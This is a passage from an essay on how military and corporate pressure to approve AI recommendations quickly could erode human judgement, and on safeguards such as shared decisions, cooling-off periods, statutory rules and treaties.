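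The change is also reaching the command structure. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later, an internal Pentagon memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

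These documents require officers to adopt AI, not to change their characters. But Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the January memo for presenting risk aversion and procedural safeguards as liabilities. Hegseth was writing about how quickly to introduce technology, not how quickly to approve a strike. An ambitious colonel might not distinguish between the two, particularly if her superiors praise officers who remove obstacles.

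Commanders would therefore most likely change because their armies required it, at first through training and time limits more than drugs. An army could teach officers to approve an AI's targets within 60 seconds and transfer those who take longer, which would also select for people who do not hesitate.

Badly written rules on human control could make this pressure worse. Suppose one army must have a person approve every strike and its enemy does not. The first army cannot leave the approval to a machine, so it can only speed up the person, by training her to doubt less or by giving her so little to read that she approves strikes without judging them. A rule meant to protect human judgement therefore has to guarantee the person enough time and information to use it, as well as requiring her approval.

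Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each strike. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, says a more basic weakness is that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons last summer (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), though this is only a step towards a law.

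### What could hold leaders back

A board could hold its chief executive to fitness rules like those for military pilots, for example by requiring her doctor to report any drug that might impair her judgement. This would help with drug use if the board wanted to know about it, but would do nothing about an executive who had hardened through training or had always been that way.

Shared decisions protect against a wider range of faults because they can work even when nobody knows why someone's judgement has failed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine in the Cuban missile crisis whose captain and political officer both agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. Accounts rely heavily on crew members' memories and disagree about how close the crew came to launching, but it clearly helped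 to have a third person with the authority to object.

The protection depends on the people being different. If three officers must all agree to a launch, and each would wrongly approve one half the time, independently of the others, they will launch by mistake 12.5 per cent of the time. If promotion has favoured officers who would wrongly approve 90 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 73 per cent. Advisers who all consult the same AI model would weaken the protection similarly.

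Cooling-off periods reduce the disadvantage of hesitating. If the freight website waited 15 minutes before awarding any contract, the rival would gain nothing by approving in one minute, and both executives would have time to read the documents. Stock exchanges in the United States halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls by 7 per cent. An exchange can do this because every trade passes through it. No such body can make two opposing armies wait, so a general who chooses to wait may lose to one who doesn't.

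A delay also helps protect against decisions made under the influence of a drug that wears off. If an executive had to confirm a large acquisition the next morning, a dose of amphetamine would be less likely to determine the outcome. The delay would not offer the same protection against a permanent change of character, because the executive would still be affected the next morning.

Any of these rules will work only if people are willing to keep it. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule disadvantages those who follow it, the greater their incentive to evade it. A ten-minute waiting period is therefore more likely to survive than a two-day one. The January strategy created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements if they slow the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military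 AI in Strategy Document*, so a waiting period would be safer in an act of Congress than in a departmental policy.

Treaties face the hardest problem, because rivals would have to verify each other's dispositions. No laboratory test can detect a missing sense of pity the way a urine test can detect a drug in an athlete. A questionnaire would not help, since a leader who had lost his scruples could easily lie on it. Even a treaty limited to drugs would require samples that leaders are unwilling to give. In February 2022 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, refused a Russian Covid test before meeting Vladimir Putin, and Reuters reported that his staff did not want Russia to get his DNA.

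Governments have a better chance of agreeing on procedures. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They set up no inspections, and it would also be hard to check what a rival's secret software is allowed to do. Still, requiring several people to approve a launch leaves traces in documents, equipment and training, which a change in a leader's attitude may not.

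A reliable test of character would also be dangerous, because whoever administered it could decide who was fit to govern. Carlsmith warns that preventing harmful kinds of competition may require frightening amounts of control.
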